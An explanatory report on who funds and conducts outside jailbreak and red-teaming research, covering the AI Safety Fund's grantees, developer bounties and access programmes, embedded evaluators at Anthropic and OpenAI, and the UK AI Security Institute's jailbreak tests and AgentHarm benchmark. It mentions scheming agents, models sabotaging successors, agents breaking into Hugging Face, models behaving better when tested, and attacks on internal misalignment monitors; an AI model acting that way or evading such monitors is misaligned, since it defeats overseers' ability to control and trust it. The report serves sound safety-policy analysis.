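The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients on December 11, 2025, almost 11 months after the first deadline. The fund had chosen them from over 100 proposals and given them more than $5 million in total, an average of more than $450,000 each.

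The Forum published a title for each project but no individual amounts. The sorting below rests on those titles.

| Recipient | Project | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Faculty AI | Automated red teaming for biosecurity risks | Attack research |
| FAR.AI | Measuring the "safety-adversary gap" in language models | Attack research |
| FutureHouse | Benchmarks for AI-designed experiments | Capability test |
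| Morgan State University | Security work by people with and without AI tools | Capability test |
| Nemesys Insights | Benchmark and human study on industrial control systems | Capability test |
| SecureBio | Whether agents can carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm | Capability test |
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Hacking risks from agents that operate a computer | Capability test |
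| Apollo Research | Monitors that detect scheming by agents | Other |
| California Institute of Technology | AI detection of protein-mimetic biological threats | Other |
| Institute for Decentralized AI | Oversight of networks of agents | Other |
| University of Toronto | How sanctions regulate groups of agents | Other |

Faculty AI's project is attack research if its automated system tries to get dangerous biological help from a model that should refuse. Automated red teaming usually means this, but the Forum defines red teaming broadly enough that the project could simply test what a model knows.

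In its update *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI uses "safety gap" for the difference between an open-weight model as released and the more dangerous version produced by removing its safeguards. FAR.AI found that this gap is growing and has published tools for measuring it. FAR.AI does not credit the fund in the update with paying for that work, but the title of its grant suggests a closely related question.

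Apollo Research's project is harder to classify. Its monitors defend against scheming, a form of misalignment in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, so there is no outside attacker. Researchers may well test the monitors by having a model try to evade them, as red teams do in control evaluations. Counting the project would raise the attack share from two in 11 to three in 11.

If Faculty AI and FAR.AI each received the average award, they received about $909,000 together, or 18% of the round. Under the budget limits in the calls, they could have received at most $1.2 million together. Some capability tests may also have involved jailbreaks, because a model that refuses to answer can look less capable than it is.

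Seven of the 11 projects fit the Forum's launch promise, which covered evaluations and red teaming together. If "red teaming" is read narrowly, as attacks on safeguards, only two do. The selection process probably wasn't the main reason there were so few, since only two of the 15 suggested topics were about resisting attacks.

Some donors also funded FAR.AI by more than one route. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists the AI Safety Fund as a principal supporter alongside Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Tallinn's money. Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn had also paid into the AI Safety Fund. If the AI Safety Fund's award stayed within its $600,000 limit, it supplied at most 2% of FAR.AI's $30 million.

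### The Forum takes over from Meridian

In June 2025 the Meridian Institute announced that it was closing, and the Forum began to manage the fund directly. Applications had closed in January, when Meridian still managed the fund, but the Forum announced the winners. It described the selection as rigorous but did not say who chose the winners, or whether Meridian had done so before it left.

The change matters because the companies in the Forum sell the models that the fund pays researchers to test. Such a funder can protect itself without suppressing results, by choosing topics that are unlikely to produce embarrassing ones or applicants who are unlikely to look for them.

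The fund had answered this concern in all three calls by saying that it was independent of its funders and that critics of those companies could still win awards. It also had a conflict-of-interest policy. Pooling the money offers some protection too, because no company alone decides who tests its product.

While Meridian was in charge, the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page described the fund as independently administered. The Forum now says that the fund supports independent research, which describes the researchers but not who chooses them. Company experts had sat on the advisory committee from the start, but under Meridian an outside body administered the grants.

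The AI Safety Fund presented the Forum's connection to leading developers as a strength that would help match research to emerging safety priorities, according to an unofficial copy of its transition notice. The argument has some merit because developers know which safeguards are failing, but they also have the most to lose if an outsider publishes the details.

SecureBio's virology test is some evidence that the fund tolerated uncomfortable findings. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the test and outperformed 94% of the experts in direct comparisons. OpenAI had helped pay for the fund, but SecureBio still published the result and won a second grant.

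But a high score in virology is also good advertising, because it shows how capable a model is. A successful jailbreak doesn't help a developer sell its model, so a fund-supported paper reporting how to break a contributor's safeguards would be better evidence of independence. The small number of attack projects doesn't show company interference either, because attack research was also a small part of spending by Open Philanthropy, which sells no models.

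### The rule that models must be deployed

In April 2024 the Frontier Model Forum said the fund would support only research on deployed versions of advanced general-purpose models. The cybersecurity and agent calls kept this requirement, but the biosecurity call also allowed projects on applications of the models and on specialised tools for biological design.

The AI Safety Fund used the Forum's definition of a frontier model, which is a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. Researchers could therefore study attacks on a model that was several months old. But the best open-weight models are close to the cutoff because they are about a year behind the best closed ones. A strict reading of the definition could have made it hard to get funding for research on white-box attacks, even though the biosecurity call specifically invited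 work on open-weight safeguards.

The main objection to studying only deployed models is that the public can already use them by the time a grantee finds a flaw. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI could have offered grantees access to unreleased models along with the money, and their joint fund was a natural place to do so. Individual developers did give some outsiders such access through their own programmes.

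One advantage of the rule is that researchers usually need no special permission to access a deployed model, and other groups can try to repeat the result until the company updates the model. The findings also concern systems that people use, which fits the fund's stated interest in risks from the widespread use of advanced AI.

The rule limiting grantees to deployed models probably harms jailbreak research less than misalignment research, because jailbreaks endanger the public mainly once outsiders can use the model. A misaligned model could sabotage its developer's work before release, and grantees would study it too late to prevent that.

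### No new awards in 2026

The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page still listed only two rounds of grants in August 2026, and the Forum has announced no awards since. It plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects that address urgent bottlenecks in safety and security, but has not said how much is left. If the fund raised $10 million and the second round cost $5 million, the other $5 million had to cover the first round, running costs and any future grants.

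The Frontier Model Forum has itself written a system for rating jailbreaks that unlock dangerous hacking abilities, with help from its member companies. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes the system, in which assessors score how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, how widely it applies, and how easy it is to find and use. The Forum is taking public comments until December 21, 2026, and plans to check whether different assessors reach similar ratings.

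## What did AI developers offer outside researchers, and on what terms?

AI developers supported outside attack research mainly with free credits, early access to models and rewards for successful attacks. Their own cash grants were small and mostly paid for other work. Developers usually chose who got help and could withdraw it. By late 2026 critics were arguing more about what recipients could see and publish than about how much the companies gave.

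### Cash grants

In December 2023 OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, who was also backing the pooled AI Safety Fund, offered $10 million for research on keeping superhuman AI systems safe. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* lists awards of $100,000 to $2 million for academic laboratories, nonprofits and individuals, and one-year fellowships of $150,000 for graduate students, half as a stipend and half for computing and research. The $75,000 for computing and research was at least ten times the cost of the processors and queries in the two-student budget.

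Attack research was eligible but wasn't a priority. OpenAI highlighted three other directions: how strong models learn from weaker supervisors, how models work internally, and how AI can help people check AI output. It mentioned adversarial robustness only in a closing list of further topics. OpenAI has not published a breakdown by topic, so the share that went to attack research is unknown. It disbanded the team behind the grants in May 2024, before any of the one-year fellowships could have ended.

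OpenAI's cybersecurity grants had a clearer connection to attacks. The programme began in June 2023 with $1 million, offered as cash or credits in units of $10,000. By March 2025 OpenAI had funded 28 projects from more than 1,000 applications. If those projects shared the whole $1 million equally, each received about $36,000, a little over half the cost of the two-student paper. One recipient was David Wagner's laboratory at UC Berkeley, which works on defences against prompt injection and had earlier received Open Philanthropy money for robustness research. Several other projects used language models to protect ordinary software. In February 2026 OpenAI promised another $10 million in credits for cyber defence through the programme.

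The other large developers had no close equivalent. In July 2024, Anthropic invited outside organisations to propose new evaluations of dangerous abilities, but it did not announce a budget. Microsoft's main programme for academics, Accelerating Foundation Models Research, gave them credits for Microsoft's cloud service and covered many subjects besides safety. Meta's 2024 call for language model evaluations focused on reasoning, social intelligence and agents. Google's academic awards included trust and safety as one of several topics.

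### Credits and fellowships

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program gives researchers up to $1,000 in credits for its models. OpenAI reviews applications every three months and accepts work on robustness and misuse. In the two-student budget, $1,000 would cover about 70% of the queries, but less than 1% if the students switched to an automated search that made a thousand attempts per request. Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program provides free credits for work on safety and alignment.

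These programmes suit researchers who already have a salary, but Anthropic's fellowships, announced in late 2024, also pay for the researcher's time. In the first call, Anthropic offered 10 to 15 people a stipend of $2,100 a week for six months and about $10,000 a month each for computing. That comes to roughly $115,000 per fellow, nearly twice the cost of the two-student paper, and between $1.1 million and $1.7 million for the group. Anthropic later raised the stipend to $3,850 a week.

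Anthropic fellows could work on adversarial robustness, among other subjects. Anthropic researchers mentor them, and the company hopes to hire some fellows, so part of this spending is for recruitment. Fellows are hard to describe as outside critics, unlike university groups with their own grants.

### Paid testing before release

OpenAI says it has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. In September 2023 it turned this into a standing Red Teaming Network, which experts in fields such as chemistry, law and computer security could apply to join. OpenAI pays members for each project and may ask for as little as five hours a year. It usually requires them to sign a confidentiality agreement. For GPT-4o, released in 2024, it used more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries.

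OpenAI hasn't published how much it pays testers in total. If 100 testers each worked ten hours at $100 an hour, testing one release would cost $100,000, but both the hours and the rate are guesses. Testers in the network also try to provoke bias and factual errors, so even an exact figure would overstate spending on jailbreaks.

In a survey of developers' safety practices, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that the American and British AI safety institutes, METR (the nonprofit evaluator formerly called ARC Evals), Apollo Research and Pattern Labs had examined its o3 model. These specialist testers received early versions of o3 as well as the final release candidates. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of long autonomous tasks, scheming, planning of laboratory work and hacking. Most of these tests were of capability or deception, not jailbreak research.

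### Bounties for jailbreaks

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay anyone who reports a flaw. When OpenAI opened one in April 2023, it excluded jailbreaks, saying they aren't separate bugs an engineer can fix one at a time. In October 2025, Google also excluded jailbreaks from its AI bounty, which offered up to $30,000 for security flaws in its AI products. OpenAI added a bounty for safety problems in March 2026. It covers attacks such as prompt injections that make an agent leak a user's data, but not ordinary jailbreaks.

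In August 2024, Anthropic began offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden questions, such as how to make chemical or biological weapons. The program was by invitation through the bounty company HackerOne, and it paid nothing for a method that worked on only one question.

The company used the bounty to test its constitutional classifiers, which are filters that screen user messages and model replies. In the first trial, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to extract answers to ten forbidden questions, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype blocked too many harmless requests to be usable, which also made it harder to jailbreak.

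Anthropic reduced the false alarms and opened the new version to the public for a week in February 2025. Participants faced eight levels, each with a question the model was supposed to refuse.

| Public challenge, February 2025 | |
|---|---|
| Participants | 339 |
| Estimated time spent | 3,700 hours |
| People who passed all eight levels | 4 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 1, plus 1 borderline case |
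| Total paid | $55,000 |

Participants could therefore beat the public version, though with considerable effort. Testing it was also cheap, at about $15 in prizes for each hour of work. If the Santa Cruz grant covered one year, and a student works 2,000 hours a year, the same time would have cost about $105,000 at the grant's rate. Anthropic paid about half that because 335 of the 339 participants were paid nothing.

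In May 2025 Anthropic raised the top reward for universal jailbreaks of its newer classifiers to $25,000, more than a third of the cost of the two-student paper. Participation was again by invitation.

### How a researcher could lose an account

Outside these programmes, jailbreaking a closed model usually breaks its owner's rules. Anthropic's usage policy forbids jailbreaks and prompt injections aimed at harmful output unless the company has authorised them. OpenAI bars users from bypassing its safeguards unless OpenAI supports the work, for example as red teaming.

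Developers enforce these rules partly with automated monitoring, which has access to the requests but not the reasons for them. The students in the worked budget would send 10,000 messages to each closed model, every one based on a forbidden request, so their activity would look much like a persistent criminal's. If they lost their account halfway through, the experiment would be incomplete, and opening another account to finish it could break the rules again.

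In September 2024 OpenAI emailed users who seemed to be trying to reveal the hidden reasoning of its new o1 model, warning that they could lose access. Marco Figueroa, who ran a bug bounty for generative AI at Mozilla, received one of the emails and complained that it obstructed legitimate red teaming.

Open-weight models avoid the problem, which gives researchers a reason to study them even when closed models are the ones most people use.

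### The safe harbour proposal

In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that developers make two promises covering good-faith research that follows the usual rules for reporting flaws and protecting privacy. More than 350 researchers and other supporters signed an accompanying open letter.

The legal promise was not to sue researchers, and the technical promise was not to suspend or close their accounts. Since a developer can't easily tell a researcher from an impostor, Longpre and colleagues suggested letting universities or other trusted bodies vouch for applicants. Otherwise, a developer could explain each suspension and offer an independent appeal. Either arrangement would reduce the developer's power to favour researchers it liked.

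After seeing an early draft, OpenAI adopted part of the legal promise by extending its existing protection for security researchers to research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety. Anthropic, Google and Meta already had some protection for people who reported security flaws, but Anthropic and Meta kept the final say on whether someone had acted in good faith. Researchers could therefore lose that protection when they need it most, after a finding the company dislikes.

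Researchers also asked the US government for an exemption from copyright law for this kind of AI research, but in October 2024 the Copyright Office declined to recommend one. It concluded that the obstacles to the research came mainly from the companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption couldn't change.

Developers who sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to give some independent evaluators free access and not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for responsible testing and publication. Signatories normally may not delay a publication by more than 30 business days. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, while Meta refused. Signatories select the evaluators themselves, using criteria they publish, so researchers who are not selected gain little.

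In January 2026 HackerOne published a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies running bounties can adopt. It includes limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service. Researchers therefore have more written protection in 2026 than in 2024, but it varies by company and programme. Someone planning a large jailbreak experiment is still wise to ask the developer first, although the developer may refuse.

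### Embedded evaluators

In 2026, AI companies gave their most generous access to a handful of organisations whose staff work inside the companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed this arrangement in September. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised outsiders "employee-like access" the same month, after the public learned how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

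In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff had begun working inside the company. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have company equipment and workspace, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. Anthropic compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise.

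OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 with agreements covering four organisations. Each has a narrower assignment:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert the company's control over them.
- METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that existing tests missed, and can set its own priorities within that run.
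- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests.
- Goodfire, which develops tools for examining the inside of models, will help monitor and debug training.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of organisations but argued that the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge. Transluce agrees about its own case, saying in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

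Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to OpenAI's employees, and that none could read its internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

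Most of this is research on misalignment. The work closest to attack research is testing monitoring systems. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for detecting misaligned agents and found new vulnerabilities. METR had done a similar exercise at Anthropic earlier that year.

### What the evaluators may publish

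Neither company demanded a general right to suppress a report. Both kept control over some of the evidence in it.

| Evaluator and host | Main limits on publication |
|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic can't veto findings, but can require redactions in agreed categories and decides what falls within them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information; employee conversations need confirmation before use |
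| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Goodfire will publish findings as the work proceeds, but writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

These limits can keep important evidence out of a published report. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help competitors. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them, and it did so. Readers therefore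 know that the redacted evidence exists but can't judge whether it supports the conclusions.

An earlier exercise went more smoothly. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR reported that, apart from exceptions it marked, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Much of the difference is probably due to the subject, since this report dealt with the risk that agents would misbehave, while information about the pace of a company's own research is valuable to its rivals.

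A further problem is that criminals could use a detailed account of a jailbreak. OpenAI had already asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A short delay is reasonable for a working attack, and security researchers commonly accept one. An indefinite delay would let a company keep selling a model without telling customers that its safeguards fail.

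Apollo negotiated some protection against OpenAI misusing its power to redact. OpenAI may not ask for a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. If an employee tells Apollo something important in conversation, Apollo must get OpenAI to confirm it formally or establish it independently. OpenAI may refuse to confirm it, but Apollo can report the refusal. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's freedom to describe such limits an essential part of the deal.

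The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal models is more restrictive. Transluce's staff will have access to at least one such model, which could be more capable than any on sale and could already be in use inside OpenAI. The public won't learn what they find. An unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes to that committee. This gives the full results to people other than OpenAI's managers, but not to anyone outside the organisation.

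### Whether money changes hands

METR refuses cash from AI companies for its evaluations but accepts free tokens. It says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided access and tokens. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in funding commitments over the previous six months. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and a place to work.

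It is less clear whether OpenAI pays Apollo Research or Goodfire for taking part in the programme. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The possibility of a future sale could still influence how Goodfire treats OpenAI, although its refusal suggests it isn't desperate to please the company.

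Anthropic pays one of its evaluators, the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes red teaming and tests of safeguards. Faculty had already received an AI Safety Fund grant for automated red teaming.

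Anthropic's $1 billion would average $200 million a year, more than the $157 million that Coefficient Giving awarded for technical safety in 2025. But an expected investment is weaker than a commitment, and the companies haven't said how much of the money would fund research on attacks against safeguards. Any total for jailbreak research that included this money would have to guess that share.

*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding over paying its evaluator itself. The company aims to have a proposal by December 15, 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to pay for them. Under Anthropic's criteria, an evaluator shouldn't depend financially on the company it evaluates. Accenture has annual revenue of about $70 billion and can survive without Anthropic's fees. But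 it also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, which gives it a reason to hope the models turn out to be safe.

### Access from the company under test

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, argues that METR cannot check Anthropic. METR has only about 35 employees, and it acknowledges that some have close social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably require METR to step aside. Free tokens are worth money even if METR would never resell them. Some of METR's funding also came through the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, from Coefficient Giving, whose main donors have invested in Anthropic.

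Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving gave money to RAND knowing it would reach METR, but admits having no proof. The value of the tokens matters less than the effect of losing them, because METR could replace lost money with donations but couldn't buy access to an unreleased model. Anthropic can also end the arrangement whenever it likes, which is a more serious problem. The comparison with banking fails here, because government examiners have authority because a bank can't dismiss them.

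Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for accepting access anyway, because testing a finished model shortly before release comes too late. A dangerous model could already have done damage inside the company, for example by tampering with its successor. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders can't observe. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published this, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but the argument doesn't depend on Apollo being the evaluator.

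Some evidence suggests that researchers who receive access still report problems. METR reported new weaknesses in the monitoring systems of both Anthropic and OpenAI. However, the Anthropic exercise covered only a subset of the company's systems, and a company that expects embarrassing results can refuse access to the relevant part. Other researchers also have trouble checking the work. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, has noted that repeating a test may require the model's weights.

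Outside researchers can get access to training records and unreleased models only from the developer, at least until a government requires developers to open them. But anyone with an account can look for jailbreaks in models already on sale, and needs only the company's promise not to close the account or sue. A broad promise of this kind, known as a safe harbour, could therefore do more for the independence of jailbreak research than having researchers work inside the company, and it would cost the developer far less.

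## How did the UK's AI Security Institute fund and carry out jailbreak research?

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the British government set up in November 2023, has done more jailbreak research with its own staff than it is known to have funded elsewhere. At most one of the 20 projects in its first grant programme is attack research. The institute had not named the winners of its second programme by May 2026, and it designed its third and largest for misalignment research.

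| Programme | Money | Projects | Attack projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants | Up to £4 million awarded | 20 | 0 or 1 |
| Challenge Fund | £5 million planned | Not published | Unknown |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | 60 | Unclear, probably few |

### The Systemic Safety Grants

In May 2024 the government offered up to £8.5 million (about $11 million at $1.30 to the pound) for research on protecting society from AI risks, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research*. The institute worked with UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British research, and the Alan Turing Institute.

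More than 300 teams applied. Over 150 outside reviewers cut the applications to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and the institute made the final choice. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* names the 20 winners, which received up to £200,000 each. The awards total at most £4 million, less than half of what the government had announced. The government had said the best projects might get more money later, which may explain part of the gap.

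Most of the grant winners study how people and institutions cope with AI, for example in courts, hospitals and hazardous industries. No project title mentions jailbreaks, and the closest project to jailbreak research is an Oxford one on the safety of agents that operate a computer, led by Adel Bibi, Philip Torr and Adam Mahdi. It covers "certification", which in robustness research usually means proving that no attack of a given size can succeed. Bibi and Torr also lead the Open Philanthropy project on instructions hidden in images. If the Oxford grant counts as attack research, the programme spent at most £200,000 (about $260,000) on such research.

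In late 2024 the institute also offered a bounty for new tests of dangerous abilities in AI agents. These are capability tests, so the bounty probably did not fund much jailbreak research. Neither the bounty nor any winner appears in *Grants*, the institute's overview of its programmes.

### The Challenge Fund

The Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 with £5 million, suited jailbreak research much better because safeguards against misuse were one of its four priorities. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches challenge fund* lists the others as alignment, resilience, and control protocols, which are procedures for supervising a model that may be untrustworthy.

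Universities and nonprofits anywhere in the world could apply to the Challenge Fund for grants of £50,000 to £200,000. The minimum, about $65,000, is almost exactly the estimated cost of the two-student jailbreak paper, so the fund suited small university groups much better than the AI Safety Fund did.

The institute wanted to fund research that would not happen without its grants. Applicants first sent an expression of interest, which the institute aimed to answer within two to four weeks. Shortlisted applicants then spent about two weeks developing a full application with one of the institute's researchers, and could expect a decision within another four weeks. Working with a researcher helped people who had never applied for government money, but it also let the institute steer projects towards its own interests before deciding whether to fund them.

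The payment terms were a problem for small organisations. The AI Security Institute first planned to pay only when a project finished. After applicants complained about this and other matters, it switched to monthly payments in arrears, according to its *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*. A team with £200,000 for a year's work would then have to cover about £17,000 at a time instead of the whole amount. The institute would consider paying one instalment early in exceptional cases.

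The institute received over a hundred applications in the first three months. Its £5 million could pay for 25 projects at the maximum grant size or 100 at the minimum. Contracts Finder (2025), the government's site for public contracts, gives the closing date as August 1, 2025.

Officials promised at the launch to announce successful projects within 12 weeks, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. The institute's overview of its grants still listed none in May 2026, so it is impossible to count how many study attacks. If the institute divided the money equally among the four priorities, safeguards received £1.25 million, or about $1.6 million. That would be more than twice the $666,000 in Open Philanthropy grants identified earlier, although some of it would have paid for defences that involve little attack work.

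### The Alignment Project

The institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from a coalition of funders. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, it later announced 60 grants and an increase in funding to £27 million (about $35 million). The average is £450,000 per project, more than twice the Challenge Fund's maximum.

| Type of funder | Members of the coalition |
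|---|---|
| Governments and public research bodies | UK AISI, UKRI, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research |
| Companies | OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic |
| Philanthropies, funds and investors | Schmidt Sciences, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy |

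OpenAI gave £5.6 million, a fifth of the total and almost half of the £12 million that the funders added after the launch. The institute did not publish the other funders' shares in its announcement. Funders such as Schmidt Sciences may include their contributions in their own figures for AI safety grants, so adding those figures to the total could count some money twice.

Through this arrangement, OpenAI helps pay for grants run by a government body that tests OpenAI's models. The conflict of interest is less serious because the money supports outside researchers, not the testers. Still, the institute has a reason to stay on good terms with a company that supplied a fifth of the funding for its largest grant programme.

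The AI Security Institute asked grant applicants how to prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when the systems try to, and how to design systems that don't try. The threat in both questions is the model itself, so a jailbreak researcher would have had to argue that a user's attack reveals something about misalignment. Control evaluations fit these questions better, so some of the 60 grants may have paid for attack research of that kind.

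The institute described three projects in detail, none of which is about attacks. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Economists led by Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives to AI oversight. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford want to make the outcome of training more predictable.

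Another grant pays five people at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, to work full time for two years on whether models can tell when someone is testing them. One of the project's leaders, Maksym Andriushchenko, is an experienced attack researcher who was the first author of the AI Security Institute's AgentHarm benchmark. This project studies a different problem, but it matters to red teams because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real criminal.

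The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and funded about one in 13. The AI Security Institute planned to open another round in summer 2026. By August, however, applications were closed and a similar programme that year was unlikely, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*.

### Budget and staff

The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which gives it far more each year than any of the institute's grant programmes has distributed. DSIT (2025) set the institute's research and development budget at £66 million (about $86 million) for 2025/26. That is over half of what Coefficient Giving awarded for technical safety in 2025, though the institute also studies chemistry, hacking, persuasion and other subjects. DSIT then planned £60 million a year until 2029/30 to "maintain current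 operations", a 9% cut before inflation.

The government changed course in October 2026 and promised the institute an additional £120 million, without specifying the period (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If the money is spread over the same four years as the planned £240 million, the institute's budget will rise by half. Ministers have also mentioned £500 million from the same Budget, but that figure includes cyber defence and protection for schools, hospitals and councils.

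The institute says it has recruited over 100 technical staff, including former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some of them may have since left, and the figure is not broken down to show how many work on safeguards and red-teaming. The government pays less than private companies, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) judge in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has been effective at bringing top technical people into government.

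Outsiders can't calculate what the institute spends on jailbreak research without a breakdown of its budget. Even one-twentieth of the 2025/26 budget would be £3.3 million (about $4.3 million), over six times the Open Philanthropy total, and it would recur every year. A search limited to grant databases would miss all of it.

### How long the institute takes to break a model

The institute's staff pose as attackers and try to get models to give answers that their developers have forbidden. They published their first results in May 2024. All five models they tested, which they did not name, were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, and some gave harmful answers even when the staff made no real attempt to get round their safeguards.

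By December 2025, the AI Security Institute had studied more than 30 leading systems and found a universal jailbreak for every one whose safeguards it tested. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the jailbroken models answered nearly as accurately as a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

The effort required to jailbreak models had changed. The institute tested two models released six months apart between 2024 and 2025, measuring how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for questions about biological misuse. The first took ten minutes because a publicly known method worked, while the second took more than seven hours and required a new method. In a talk that month, *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) presented further comparisons from the institute's tests.

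| What differs | Easier target | Harder target | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | Earlier model, 10 minutes | Later model, over 7 hours | 40 |
| Subject of the request | Other harmful content, 10 minutes | Biological misuse, 5 hours | 30 |
| Access | Open-weight model | Closed model | 15 |

The rise from ten minutes to seven hours is progress, but it was measured on only two models, in one of the best-defended subjects. The institute found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. The time also depends on the attacker, so if the institute's experts became more skilled between the two tests, the safeguards improved by more than the comparison suggests.

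Seven hours is also a short time for a skilled person. Participants in Anthropic's public challenge worked a combined total of about 3,700 hours to find one clear universal jailbreak. The systems and rules were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they fit the institute's expectation that a novice would take far longer than its experts. At a guessed rate of $100 an hour, the seven-hour attack would cost about $700 in labour. The institute's main expense is probably keeping people who can do this, rather than the hours they work on any one model.

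The tests measured whether a model complied, but not whether a novice could use its answer to hurt anyone. They also included no models released after October 2025, so they are weak evidence about the safeguards on systems sold in late 2026.

The institute didn't name the two models because it wanted to show trends without comparing developers. The results are less useful to customers, who can't tell whether they are buying the ten-minute model or the seven-hour one, though developers get more detail. In March 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the institute's testing had found many vulnerabilities in models, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

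### AgentHarm

The institute released the AgentHarm benchmark in October 2024 with Gray Swan AI, a company that tests and protects AI systems. AgentHarm tests whether an AI agent will carry out a harmful task with several steps, such as committing fraud, and whether it can still do the task competently after a jailbreak. Most earlier jailbreak benchmarks tested whether a chatbot would answer a forbidden question. The agent's tools are simulated, so it can't hurt anyone during the test.

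AgentHarm has 110 basic tasks in 11 categories of harm, expanded to 440 by varying the wording and details. In the first results, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 49% of the harmful requests, but only 14% when Andriushchenko and colleagues added a simple jailbreak template. Refusals by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 85% to 17%. Mistral Large 2 refused about 1% even without a jailbreak.

These results are now of historical interest because developers have replaced all three models several times. A fixed template also becomes a weak test once developers know about it.

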